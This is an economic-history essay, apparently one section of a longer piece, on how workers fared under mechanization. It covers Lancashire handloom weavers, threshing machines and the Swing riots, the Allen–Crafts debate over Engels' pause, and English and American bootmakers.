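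Mill owners also preferred not to hire grown men for power looms, because women and children accepted lower wages and seemed easier to control, as Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* explains. Lyons's study of how Lancashire families responded to the decline found that women and children made up most of the early factory workforce. A weaver's household could therefore gain some income from the mills while his own earnings kept falling. The family as a whole may have adjusted years before he did, if he ever did.

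Weavers also lived close together, so a slump hit them and their neighbors at once. Weavers made up about 40 percent of east Lancashire's population in the mid-1820s. During the depression of 1825 to 1827, perhaps half to three-quarters of them had too little work or none, and those who had work earned 5 to 8 shillings a week. In April 1826, crowds spent four days destroying the power looms in the area's mills.

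Even so, new people kept joining the trade. If 2.5 percent of weavers died or retired each year, about 66,000 people would have had to take up weaving between 1820 and 1831 to keep the total at 240,000, even though weaving already paid less than the mills. Many were presumably weavers' own children. Thompson describes small children winding bobbins and adolescents working a second or third loom, so a child could learn the trade at home and earn something immediately. This made sense for a poor family, but it kept the occupation from shrinking through deaths and retirements.

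In 1808 the weavers tried to get Parliament to set a minimum wage, and *The Industrial Revolution* reports that many employers would have accepted one. The campaign for state regulation of wages ended after the failed strike of 1813. A legal minimum would have helped the weavers who kept their work, but by the logic of Allen's model it would also have made power looms profitable sooner. Handloom weaving might then have declined faster, with more dismissals.

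When the workforce did shrink, it fell by about 9 percent a year between 1831 and 1847, according to Wood's figures, far faster than ordinary deaths and retirements could explain. Thompson believed that the weavers largely died out, many prematurely, but historians have gathered little evidence on early deaths. The number of hand weavers fell by 187,000 over those years, while cotton mills of all kinds added 90,000 jobs, so at least half of the decline must have come from people who died, stopped working or found work outside cotton. *The Industrial Revolution* repeats a claim, made at the time of an official inquiry around 1840, that comparatively few handlooms had gone out of use because the trade had grown so much. That was true of the 1820s, but by 1839 the number of hand weavers had already fallen by more than 40 percent.

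### Dating the transition

Power looms took about 30 years to reach 55 percent of cotton cloth production, from around 1803, when mill owners could first combine Horrocks's loom with a dressing machine, to 1832. Their share reached 95 percent roughly thirteen years later. Counting from Cartwright's first patent would add nearly two decades, but his looms were never profitable.

The weavers who stayed never recovered, as their average earnings fell below those of mill workers soon after 1815 and did not catch up again. By the middle of the century, according to Allen's figures, building laborers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as the remaining hand weavers. A man who took up the loom at 20 in 1800 was 51 when weavers began leaving the trade in large numbers in 1831, and few mills would have hired him at that age.

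Weavers who left in the 1820s or 1830s may have done better, but Wood's averages exclude people once they left the trade. For the group as a whole, thirty years is a reasonable minimum for the adjustment, from 1815 to the mid-1840s. By then three-quarters of the weavers were gone, and those who remained were still poor.

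## Did threshing machines cause the Swing riots, and when did farm laborers recover?

Threshing separates grain from the husks and straw. Before machines, laborers did it in barns with a flail, a wooden club hinged to a long handle. It was the main winter work in the grain districts, and Caprettini and Voth (2020) report in *Rage against the Machines* that it supplied up to half of a rural laborer's winter income. A landowner from Canterbury estimated that threshing would employ at least fifteen men until May in his parish, where nobody had a machine. The wives and daughters of many laborers had already lost their income from spinning.

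Andrew Meikle invented the first successful threshing machine in Scotland in 1786. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as with a flail. A man with a flail threshed five or six bushels of wheat a day, so six men needed about five weeks to thresh 1,000 bushels by hand, but only one week with a machine. Farmers often had women and boys feed the machine because their wages were lower, so men could lose even that remaining week of work.

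Collins, in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, finds that by 1815 most large grain farms in northern England and southern Scotland had a threshing machine. Southern farmers bought them more slowly, mostly after 1810, when prices fell and the machines became more reliable. After the wars with France ended, nearly a third of a million soldiers came home in 1816 and 1817 while grain prices were collapsing. Laborers in East Anglia broke threshing machines in 1816 and again in 1822.

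### The riots of 1830

On 24 August 1830, about two dozen men broke a threshing machine in the Elham Valley in Kent, after warning local farmers to stop using the machines. Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that a court gave the first offenders only four days in jail, and that laborers elsewhere took this as approval. Threatening letters began to arrive, signed "Swing" after a fictitious captain. By the end of November the protests had crossed southern England and reached East Anglia.

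The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), counted 1,475 incidents, a figure that *The violent Captain Swing?* repeats. Caprettini and Voth use a later database that runs to the end of 1832 and lists about 3,000. Crowds attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone, but most incidents were fires, threatening letters, or demonstrations for higher wages and more generous parish relief. The courts sent 644 people to prison, transported 505 to Australia and hanged 19.

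Researchers attribute the riots to several causes besides machines. The weather was bad, the harvest was poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived. Enclosure had taken away common land where laborers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Irish migrants competed for harvest work, and the Poor Law, under which each parish taxed local property to support its poor, was under strain. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match.

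The machines also do not explain well why the riots happened when they did, since in many places farmers had used them for decades before anyone attacked them. A farm at Bignor in West Sussex had installed one nearly forty years before the riots there. Machines could still explain why some parishes rioted and others did not, and Caprettini and Voth tested this.

### How much of the unrest did machines cause?

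They searched 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, nearly all for farms for sale or rent. They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes and added machines listed in official farming surveys. Among the 9,674 parishes in the study, those with a recorded machine had a 26.1 percent chance of a riot, compared with 13.6 percent for the rest.

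Caprettini and Voth found that each recorded threshing machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more incidents in a parish, after adjusting for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from Elham and other features. The average parish had 0.31 incidents. An earlier version of the paper, *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2019), separated attacks on machines from other unrest. About three-quarters of the extra incidents were of other kinds, so the association isn't simply due to crowds needing a machine before they can break one.

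A plain comparison could still mislead, since farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, so Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrument. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and British farmers preferred to grow it on lighter soils because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. A parish made up entirely of heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.218 fewer incidents. If soil mattered only through machines, dividing one by the other gives the effect of a single machine:

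$$\frac{0.218}{0.034} \approx 6.4 \text{ incidents}$$

Adjusting for regional differences raises this to 6.6.

The estimate of 6.4 incidents per threshing machine is too large to take literally. With 0.062 recorded machines per parish, it implies 0.40 incidents per parish, more than actually happened. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 3 to 10 incidents per machine, but even at the low end, machines would account for about 60 percent of the unrest.

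Undercounting of machines explains part of the problem. Crowds attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If advertisements recorded about one machine in nine, the effect per actual machine is about 0.7 incidents. The implied total number of incidents doesn't change, however, because the smaller effect applies to nine times as many machines. The excess must come from chance, from applying one average effect to every parish, or from soil affecting riots in some other way.

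Caprettini and Voth defend their instrument by showing that parishes with heavy soil had similar poor relief, population density and occupations to other parishes, and no less unrest before 1830. The last check is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on only 679 recorded fires and machine attacks over seven decades and can't detect anything that hit wheat parishes only around 1830, as the poor harvest might have. Machines seem to have caused a substantial part of the unrest, but how much is still uncertain.

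Newspaper advertisements also miss farms that never changed hands and probably most machines that traveled from farm to farm. A machine advertised in 1808 may have been scrap by 1830. Random errors of this kind make the plain comparison understate the effect. Systematic errors could overstate it. For example, a farm for sale during a depression may have been failing, and its laborers may have had other reasons to be angry. Newspapers also supplied many of the riot reports, so parishes near a town that printed a newspaper could appear to have more machines and more unrest. The result holds when Caprettini and Voth adjust for distance to the nearest such town.

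### Where other work was available

The link between machines and riots was much weaker near manufacturing centers. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes into two halves at 74 kilometers from the nearest of 15 such centers. Each recorded machine was associated with about a third as many extra incidents in the closer half as in the more distant half. They interpret this as laborers moving to the towns instead of protesting. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, presumably because laborers there had fewer other means of support.

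They call both results suggestive, because the soil instrument is too weak to use on half the sample. The enclosure data are also crude, since every parish in a registration district gets the same figure. Parishes near industry may also have differed in other ways, such as having higher farm wages to begin with.

The history of the north, though, also suggests that threshing machines were not enough to cause an uprising by themselves. If they had been, the north should have risen first, because its farmers had adopted the machines earlier and more thoroughly than any others in England. Yet Hobsbawm and Rudé found only two machines broken in Yorkshire during the riots.

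### Did the riots stop the machines?

The Swing riots reduced the use of threshing machines for a while in much of the south. Collins, citing Hobsbawm and Rudé, reports that many farmers put their machines away to placate the laborers, and that some landlords ordered their tenants to do so. Griffin considers this arguably the riots' greatest success and finds that in many districts the machines did not come back into general use until the start of the 1840s. Collins says they spread faster from 1835. Both could be right if some districts went back to machines sooner than others. The evidence comes from local reports rather than counts of machines before and after the riots, so the delay could have been as short as five years in one place and more than ten in another.

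Farmers who tried to go back to threshing machines took a risk, because attacks continued after the harsh sentences that Hobsbawm and Rudé believed had largely crushed the movement. Griffin (2009), in *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?*, went back to the archives for the south-east and found almost eleven times as many deliberate fires between Christmas 1830 and the end of 1831 as Hobsbawm and Rudé had counted. At Barham in Kent, a crowd broke a farmer's threshing machine in July 1831, nine months after machine-breakers had first targeted him. When magistrates arrested a suspect, someone burned the farmer's wheat. At Fareham in Hampshire, arsonists attacked even a farmer who had long since stopped using his machine.

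Open attacks on machines then became rare. Griffin finds just one in the south-east in 1832 and 1833, and suggests few machines were left to attack.

The 1826 riots against power looms had no such effect. Crowds destroyed about 1,000 looms, but mill owners installed tens of thousands more over the next decade. Farmers were easier to intimidate, because their barns and stacks stood in the open and they lived among the people they had put out of work. They also had less to gain from machines, because a farmer who dismissed his threshers saved their wages but then helped to support them through the parish tax. Some parishes paid farmers to keep using the flail. The radical journalist William Cobbett had defended machinery in 1816, but after the riots he argued that threshing machines were not profitable.

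Farmers still had an incentive to mechanize despite the tax, because each kept all the savings from his machine but shared the cost of relief with his neighbors. That may be why farmers who knew the system well still bought machines, and why many stopped using them only when all farmers were threatened.

The riots brought laborers mostly temporary relief. Many farmers raised wages out of fear in the autumn of 1830 but soon cut them again. Early in 1831, farmers at Billingshurst in Sussex jointly reduced married men's pay to 10 shillings a week. That November, when 99 men in the parish had no regular employer, about 100 laborers went to the parish authorities to demand 2 shillings a day. Some landowners began renting small plots to laborers, which let families grow food but did not replace a winter's wages.

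### When did winter work return?

The best measure of winter unemployment comes from the 1834 Poor Law inquiry, in which parishes reported how many farm laborers were out of work in each season. In the 574 parishes with usable answers, the unemployment rate averaged 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer. Each recorded threshing machine added about 2 points to that gap, according to the 2019 version of Caprettini and Voth's study. The published article describes 7.6 and 5.5 percent as the winter unemployment rates with and without machines, but its summary table gives an average winter rate of 12.8 percent, so the 7.6 and 5.5 must be the differences between winter and summer rates.

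Two points is a small effect for a machine that could do most of a winter's threshing. The true effect in the late 1820s was probably larger, though no survey from those years can confirm it. Many farmers had already put their machines away by 1834, and parishes where nobody advertised the machines are counted as having none. The survey question also missed men who had some work but not enough.

Before 1834, the Poor Law had often paid relief to able-bodied people in their own homes. Parliament restricted this in 1834 and pushed them toward the workhouse, where the parish had to house and feed the whole family. Collins argues that employers then more often found it cheaper to keep a man on through the winter than to pay for his family in the workhouse. In five Norfolk districts, the number of able-bodied men on relief fell by 20 percent between 1835 and 1840, and spending on the poor fell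 by almost 25 percent.

These figures probably exaggerate the recovery. The law was designed to make relief unattractive, so a man could leave the rolls and still be just as short of work. Descriptions of the villages are better evidence. In 1849 observers in Suffolk thought laborers' conditions had improved greatly. In Northamptonshire, where 30 or 40 families in a village had once lived permanently on relief, only a few young men were out of work in winter. Conditions may still have worsened for part of the 1840s.

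After 1850 people left the countryside quickly, and the number of farm laborers began to fall. Railways contributed to this by hiring men to build the lines and by making it cheaper to leave, although their effect is hard to separate from that of jobs in the towns. With fewer men competing for work, farmers had to offer better terms to keep them and had more reason to buy machines. Threshing machines therefore spread faster when they did laborers less harm. Many employers remained cautious even in the 1860s. Some had started by threshing only their wheat by machine and leaving the barley for men with flails.

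Large farms in the north took about 30 years to adopt threshing machines. Farms in the south took at least 55, counting from Meikle's machine to the 1840s. The riots account for perhaps a decade at most of the gap between north and south, since the south was already well behind in 1815. It took until the 1880s for machines to thresh nearly all British grain.

Winter unemployment was a serious problem for southern laborers from about 1815 and eased sometime between the late 1830s and 1850, so local recovery took roughly 20 to 35 years. That range covers the whole farm depression, which machines only partly caused. It also describes work and relief, not pay, and no source follows the threshers themselves. Some of the improvement came from people leaving, and the village reports do not record whether they found anything better.

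## Did British wages really stall for half a century?

Spinners, weavers and threshers were large groups, but most British workers had other jobs, so average pay could have risen while theirs fell. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argued that average pay hardly rose for decades. He estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent from 1780 to 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the average real wage by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class accused industrialists of growing rich "on the misery of the mass of wage earners".

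The worst stretch was 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year and real wages did not grow. Economists worried about AI have cited these decades as a precedent, which prompted the economic historian Nicholas Crafts to recalculate the figures with newer data. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he also found slow wage growth, but a smaller gap between wages and output and no lasting fall in labor's share of income.

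### How scarce capital could hold wages down

Since the average real wage equals the labor share times output per worker, Allen reasoned that the labor share must have been falling while wages lagged. In his series, it fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 percent by the mid-nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from about 20 percent to over 40 percent. He built a model to explain why this happened and why it stopped.

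In the model, technical progress lets each worker do the work of more than one. Output depends on capital, farmland and the number of "effective" workers, which is the actual number multiplied by an index of technology. The index grew by about 0.4 percent a year before 1800 and 1.3 percent in the three decades after, and the population was also growing quickly. The number of effective workers therefore grew faster than the stock of machines, buildings and houses they needed. Capital became scarce, and each pound invested earned more. Allen puts the profit rate at about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century and over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth.

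Whether scarce capital also takes a larger share of income depends on how easily employers can do without it. The *elasticity of substitution* measures this as the percentage by which employers change the ratio of capital to labor when the relative cost of the two changes by one percent. If it equals one, they cut back on expensive capital just enough to leave its share of income unchanged. In Allen's model it is about 0.2, so they can hardly cut back at all, and the owners of capital collect a larger share. He gives two reasons for the low number. Much of the investment went into housing and other town building, and every new job in a town required about the same amount of it. Also, most industries had not yet mechanized, and people in them used much the same tools whether labor was cheap or expensive.

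High profits eventually end the pause, because they pay for new capital. Household budgets from the period indicate that workers on average saved nothing. In the model, all saving therefore comes from capitalists, who save 19.6 percent of profits, and landlords, who save 13.8 percent of rents:

$$\frac{I}{Y} = 0.196\,\phi_K + 0.138\,\phi_T$$

$I/Y$ is the fraction of national income that goes into investment, and $\phi_K$ and $\phi_T$ are the shares of income that go to profits and rents. If profits and rents are each 20 percent of income, the country invests 6.7 percent of its income. If profits rise to 40 percent and rents fall to 10, it invests 9.2 percent. Actual investment rose from about 6 percent in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s. On Allen's account, capital was growing as fast as the number of effective workers by around 1850. Because capital was no longer getting scarcer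 relative to effective workers, the labor share stopped falling and wages rose along with output per worker.

Allen had figures for national output in only a handful of years, too few to estimate the model statistically, so he chose its parameters to fit certain facts. He set the labor share at 68 percent in 1770 and 58 percent in 1860, and adjusted the technology index until the model's output matched the historical figures. Although he used no information about the shares between those dates, the model produced flat wages early in the nineteenth century, a doubling of the profit rate between 1800 and 1840, and faster wage growth beginning at about the right time. It also roughly reproduced the decades from 1860 to 1913, though with larger errors.

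Allen's model is decent evidence that scarce capital could have caused a pause in wage growth with the right timing. It doesn't show that the labor share fell, because Allen put a ten-point fall into the model, and the low elasticity follows from that. If the labor share was stable, the model explains a fall that didn't happen.

### Did the labor share fall?

Crafts first corrected the figure for output growth. Using Allen's method, he found that output per worker rose 39 percent between 1780 and 1840, not 46 percent. Newer national accounts by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and colleagues give 38 percent.

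The table shows output per worker and wages in Crafts's data, with 1770 set at 100. It also gives his estimates of the labor share alongside those he takes from Allen's 2009 data.

| Year | Output per worker | Wages, adjusted for consumer prices | Wages, adjusted for output prices | Labor share, Crafts (%) | Labor share, Allen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
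| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59.0 | 48.3 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 | 60.7 | 49.9 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 | 65.3 | 47.4 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60.2 | 44.4 |

Over the fifty years to 1820, output per worker rose by about 16 percent and real wages by about 12 percent. Both grew slowly, but wages nearly kept up with output. The gap then widened, and by 1840 the total gains were 44 percent for output per worker and 27 percent for real wages. It had mostly closed by 1850.

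Crafts's other correction concerns prices. Suppose a mill worker earns 10 shillings a week. New machines let her make twice as much cloth, the price of cloth halves, and the price of bread stays the same. Her cloth sells for the same total as before, so her 10 shillings are the same share of it. Comparing her doubled output of cloth with the unchanged amount of bread her wage buys would make it look, wrongly, as if her employer had kept the entire gain.

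Something like this happened in Britain as cotton cloth became cheaper. To calculate the labor share, Crafts therefore adjusted wages for the prices of everything Britain produced, not for the prices of what workers bought. Measured this way, wages rose by 65.3 percent between 1770 and 1850, and output per worker rose by 54.3 percent:

$$\text{labor share in 1850} = 61.0\% \times \frac{1.653}{1.543} \approx 61.0\% \times 1.07 \approx 65.3\%$$

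The 1850 figure makes Crafts's case look stronger than it is, because labor's share was back to 60.2 percent in 1860, slightly below where it began. His figures for wages and output imply about 62 percent in 1860, but this small inconsistency doesn't affect the argument. Crafts and Allen both have labor receiving 55.8 percent of national income in 1800, because Crafts took his starting value from Allen's data. By 1860 Allen's figure had fallen to 44.4 percent, so their estimates for that year differ by almost a sixth of national income.

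Profits also rose in Crafts's account, from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860. But the share going to land rents fell from 22 percent to less than 9 over the same period, so businessmen gained mostly at the expense of landowners.

But prices can't explain the whole disagreement. Allen also calculated the labor share in the money of the time, which requires no price index. That share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, not much less than the seven-point fall in his main series. In Crafts's formula the price index cancels out, leaving money wages divided by money income, yet his labor share rises by about three points over the same years. Since both use Feinstein's money wages, they must disagree about how fast national income grew in money terms. Allen relied on older estimates by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who used tax returns to estimate income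 from property, while Crafts relied on the accounts by Broadberry and colleagues, who added up what the economy produced.

Most other estimates are closer to Crafts's. In a later study, from 2019, Allen himself estimated the labor share from tables, drawn up at the time, of the number and income of families in each class. He found a share of 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846, and 55.1 percent in 1867. An independent estimate for 1856 is 57.8 percent. None of these sources is precise enough to rule out a fall of two or three points, but a fall of eleven looks unlikely.

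### How much did pay rise?

The wage figures are in dispute too. Crafts kept the pay data that Allen had used, so that any difference in their results would come from the rest of the calculation. Other historians have found much faster growth between 1780 and 1840:

| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
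| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

The pessimistic estimates start from Charles Feinstein's 1998 series for the average earnings of British manual workers. Gregory Clark's estimates are the most optimistic. In *The Condition of the Working-Class in England, 1209-2004*, he used the wages of building workers and found no upward trend before 1800 but rapid growth afterwards. By his figures, wages grew faster than output per worker.

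Clark and Feinstein disagree mainly about prices. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen compared their price indexes item by item and built a new one from the better parts of each. He judged some of Clark's changes to be improvements but many others mistakes, and his index came out much closer to Feinstein's. When he reran his model of the pause with Clark's wages, the pause was still there, though the shift of income away from labor was smaller.

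Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, object to a different part of the usual method. Historians have often estimated yearly income from daily pay by assuming that people always worked 250 days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf instead collected records of 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year, from 1260 to 1850. By comparing yearly with daily pay, they estimate that the working year grew from less than 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. They find that labor's share of income was below 60 percent in early industrialization and then recovered to about 65 percent, which they describe as a "more nuanced" version of Engels' pause.

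There are reasons to be cautious about the faster growth that Humphries and Weisdorf find. Men hired by the year usually received board and lodging as well as cash. Humphries and Weisdorf value these at the cost of a fixed basket of goods, and adjust for inflation using the cost of the same basket. Board and lodging therefore count as one basket in every year, so the series misses any change in how well employers fed and housed their men. It also covers only men, while many families were losing the income that women had earned by spinning. Humphries and Weisdorf also note that workers probably achieved their gains by working more days a year, which would mean that their daily pay rose by less than their annual income.

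Allen also did not adjust output per worker for longer hours, and he acknowledges that some of the productivity growth he reports may come from people working harder.

Feinstein's series, with or without Allen's price index, still seems the best guide to average earnings in these decades. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, attribute the slow growth of the national average to stagnation in the south of England combined with significant growth in the north. The wool spinners and threshers who lost their work in the southern grain counties therefore lived where other wages were also stagnating.

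### What held living standards back?

One can split the growth of workers' purchasing power into three parts:

$$\text{real wage} = \text{labor share} \times \text{output per worker} \times \frac{\text{output prices}}{\text{consumer prices}}$$

In Crafts's data for 1800 to 1840, the labor share rose by a factor of 1.06 and output per worker by a factor of 1.26, while output prices fell by 13 percent relative to consumer prices. Real wages therefore rose by 16 percent in forty years (1.06 × 1.26 × 0.87 = 1.16). If consumer prices had moved in line with output prices, real wages would have risen by about 34 percent.

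**Food prices and war.** The wars with France and a run of bad harvests made food expensive at the start of the nineteenth century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Expensive food would raise the prices workers paid relative to the prices of what they produced, but cheaper exports also contributed to this change. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of British exports relative to imports fell by more than 40 percent, so foreign buyers of cotton goods got part of the benefit of British machines. Crafts's data cannot separate the effect of cheaper exports from that of the Corn Laws.

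War alone can't explain the stagnation, since real wages rose by only about 2 percent between 1820 and 1830, well after the fighting ended. The repeal of the Corn Laws is a weak explanation for the recovery. If cheaper food had been the main cause, real wages should have risen noticeably faster than wages adjusted for output prices. Between 1840 and 1850, real wages rose by 17 percent and wages adjusted for output prices rose by 18 percent.

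Allen dismisses these causes more firmly because his model tracks wages without them. This is a weak reason, because he fitted the model to the beginning and end of the period, and its parameters may have absorbed the effects of whatever he left out.

**Slow productivity growth.** Crafts's own explanation is that the early machines added little to national output. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of workers, and farming and most services had changed little. Steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its largest contribution came in the third quarter of the century, nearly a hundred years after James Watt's patent. If this is right, workers waited mainly because there was little growth to share, not because employers kept it.

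England's population grew at an unprecedented rate as people married younger and fewer died of smallpox and typhus. Crafts and Mills estimate that before 1760 the population could grow by only 0.4 percent a year without lowering real wages, and that after 1760 it could grow by 1.5 percent, which is about how fast it was growing at the peak rate around 1815. They calculate that without the changes in births and deaths, real wages would have grown by 1.15 percent a year between 1780 and 1840, instead of 0.15 percent. At the higher rate, wages would have nearly doubled over those sixty years.

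A doubling is probably too much. Crafts and Mills warn that their model ignores any effect of population on invention, and Allen's model gives a smaller effect. When he removed population growth entirely, wages kept pace with output per worker and would have been 46 percent higher in 1840 than in 1780. Still, studies using separate methods find that population had a large effect. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 while accounting for the effect of population on wages. In their 2021 working paper, they put productivity growth at 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860, and attributed the stagnation of wages to rapid population growth.

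Allen objects that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly. Population growth alone was therefore not enough to hold wages down, but it could still have played a large role earlier, when productivity was growing more slowly. The size of that role affects how much of the wage stall can be attributed to machines. If the population would have grown quickly anyway, average wages would have fallen without the new technology, even though that technology ruined particular groups of workers.

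Allen's explanation, that scarce capital held down wages, partly overlaps with population growth, because in his model a larger population needs more houses and equipment. But Crafts finds little sign that capital became scarcer at the right time. He estimates that the profit rate rose from about 10 percent in 1770 to 15 percent in 1800, when technical progress was still slow. It then fell slightly, to 14 percent, between 1800 and 1830, when Allen's mechanism should have been strongest. Business records fit Allen somewhat better, with returns of 9 to 13 percent in cotton around 1800 and 12 to 16 percent in wool in the 1850s, but these are different industries. A shortage of capital may have delayed wage growth, though probably by less than Allen thought.

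The economist Arthur Lewis proposed in 1954 that factories in a poor country can hire at a constant low wage as long as the countryside has surplus labor. Allen rejects this explanation for Britain because farming employed only 36 percent of workers in 1801, against 75 to 80 percent in the countries Lewis had in mind, and because parish relief encouraged men to stay in their villages. His objection is convincing for men, but less so for women and children, whom mill owners preferred to hire and who had lost hundreds of thousands of spinning jobs. Their availability could have held down factory pay without showing up in figures on male farm workers.

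**Weak bargaining power.** Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824, and few workers could vote. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages are unlikely to rise with productivity when workers cannot push for a share of the gains. If employers had used their power to keep those gains, the labor share should have fallen during the ban. In Crafts's series it rose, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.7 percent in 1830, while in Allen's it fell by about six points. The importance of bargaining power therefore depends largely on which series is right. Employers may also have used their power to demand longer hours, which would not reduce the labor share. Humphries and Weisdorf leave open whether people chose the longer working year or were forced into it.

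### How long was the wait?

On Allen's figures, wages began to grow as fast as output per worker around 1840, about sixty years after the start of the pause. The labor share did not return to its late eighteenth-century level until around 1900, so wages took more than a century to catch up fully. In Crafts's series, the labor share fell by about five points between 1770 and 1800 and had regained nearly all of that by 1830. The fall and recovery also took sixty years, but the loss was much smaller, and most of it came before steam power or the power loom had any real effect on the economy.

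The slow growth of living standards is better established than a large fall in the labor share. Even in Crafts's data, real wages rose by only about 5 percent between 1790 and 1830, while output per worker rose by 20 percent. Someone who started work at 15 in 1790 was 55 in 1830. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth similarly note in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015) that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the productivity gains of the Industrial Revolution. Clark's series and Humphries and Weisdorf's series imply a shorter delay, but Humphries and Weisdorf's does so partly because it counts income from extra days of work.

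## Why were bootmakers and telephone operators absorbed more easily?

Researchers can follow individual English bootmakers and American telephone operators from one census to the next, unlike workers in the earlier groups. Both groups fared better under mechanization than the hand weavers did, although older operators often fared badly.

### How English bootmaking changed without mass dismissals

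In 1851 England had about 220,000 bootmakers, roughly one worker in thirty, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. Most were artisans. Cordwainers, mainly men, made shoes by traditional methods, and binders, often women, sewed together the leather pieces of the upper. The sewing machine threatened the binders first. Organized workers kept it out of England in 1855, but employers were using it by 1858.

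That year the American Lyman Blake invented a machine for sewing soles onto shoes. Crick, a Leicester manufacturer, had also found a cheaper way to attach them, using iron rivets. New methods did not always win customers immediately. According to a story in British History Online's *The City of Leicester*, the usual shops would not take Crick's first shoes, so he sold them through a chimney sweep who kept a market stall.

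Historians usually sort British census occupations into about 800 categories based mostly on industry, so a man sewing boots by hand and a woman running a machine in a boot factory can both appear as bootmakers. *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* (Vipond, 2022) showed that the census takers' original wording distinguishes about 15,000 occupations. Vipond used machine learning to sort more than 170 million records from 1851 to 1911 by the task each person did.

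In her doctoral thesis, Vipond found that bootmaking lost 152,000 artisan jobs over those sixty years and gained 144,000 new jobs, mostly in factories. Total employment barely changed, and the trade still had about 213,000 workers in 1911.

These counts do not show how much of the artisans' decline came from job losses rather than attrition. In preliminary results from 2020, Vipond estimated that the changes had left about 30,000 women unemployed and displaced 110,000 men. She later linked individuals across censuses and found that incumbents, particularly men, had rarely been displaced and that the decline came from a lack of young recruits.

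Linking census records can go wrong when two people share a name and an age. British censuses recorded birthplaces in detail, which makes such mistakes less likely. Vipond's result also held when she changed the rules for matching people.

### Why the artisans kept their work

Roughly a third of the artisan jobs still existed in 1911. The decline averaged about 2 percent a year, slow enough for deaths and retirements to account for most of it. Vipond argues that slow adoption left some demand for the old skills, and the people who already had those skills met it.

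The remaining demand for handwoven cotton had not protected the weavers, whose trade kept attracting newcomers. But young men stayed out of artisan bootmaking, so the older men had fewer rivals for the shrinking amount of handwork. The young men probably also had better alternatives than a weaver's son had in 1820, because average wages were growing again by the 1850s.

Total employment in bootmaking held steady because boots became cheaper and people bought more of them. Workers with the new machines could make more than four times as much as artisans. If all 144,000 new workers matched that rate and the remaining artisans worked at their old pace, output would have nearly tripled. That is an upper estimate, since the new jobs included clerks, foremen and wholesalers. England's population roughly doubled over the same period, so much of the extra demand came from population growth. Bootmaking's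 share of all jobs therefore fell by about half, and a smaller proportion of each new generation could find work in it.

This transition may not have been painless. British censuses did not record earnings, so an artisan who kept his trade while his pay fell would count as undisplaced, as would most hand weavers in 1820. Women may also have fared worse than men. Nearly every county lost about 90 percent of its binders, while the new jobs for women on sewing machines were concentrated in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. A binder in Devon would have had to move across the country to take one. Bootmakers in at least one district clearly expected harm, since thousands of them went on strike for more than a year.

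### American shoemakers had less time

Bootmakers' trade did not protect them from competition from machines. Blake sold his patent for the sole-sewing machine to the businessman Gordon McKay, and American factories began using the "McKay stitcher" in 1861. It sewed soles 60 times faster than an artisan. McKay licensed it in only a few places, and in 1870 about 700 of the machines were spread across 15 counties. But railroads carried the shoes across the country.

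Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, used this pattern to measure the harm. He compared shoemakers in places where McKay factories could ship shoes cheaply, and where competition was therefore greater, with shoemakers in places that were more expensive to reach and with people in other occupations. Within ten years, shoemakers in the most exposed tenth of counties were 23 percentage points more likely to have left traditional shoemaking than those in the least exposed tenth, which implies exit rates of about 67 percent and 44 percent, respectively.

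Many who left took less skilled work. Among shoemakers with more than $100 of property, those in highly exposed counties owned 16 percent less in 1870, a difference worth about 1.3 years of a shoemaker's wages. Their children were less likely to stay in school and more likely to enter low-wage occupations, and some effects lasted until 1900.

Artisans in England probably did better because the change took longer to reach most of them. But nobody has compared the two countries by the same measures. Cockriel had data on what shoemakers owned. English census records don't include this, so some English artisans may have lost property without Vipond being able to detect it.

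### A city's switchboard could close overnight

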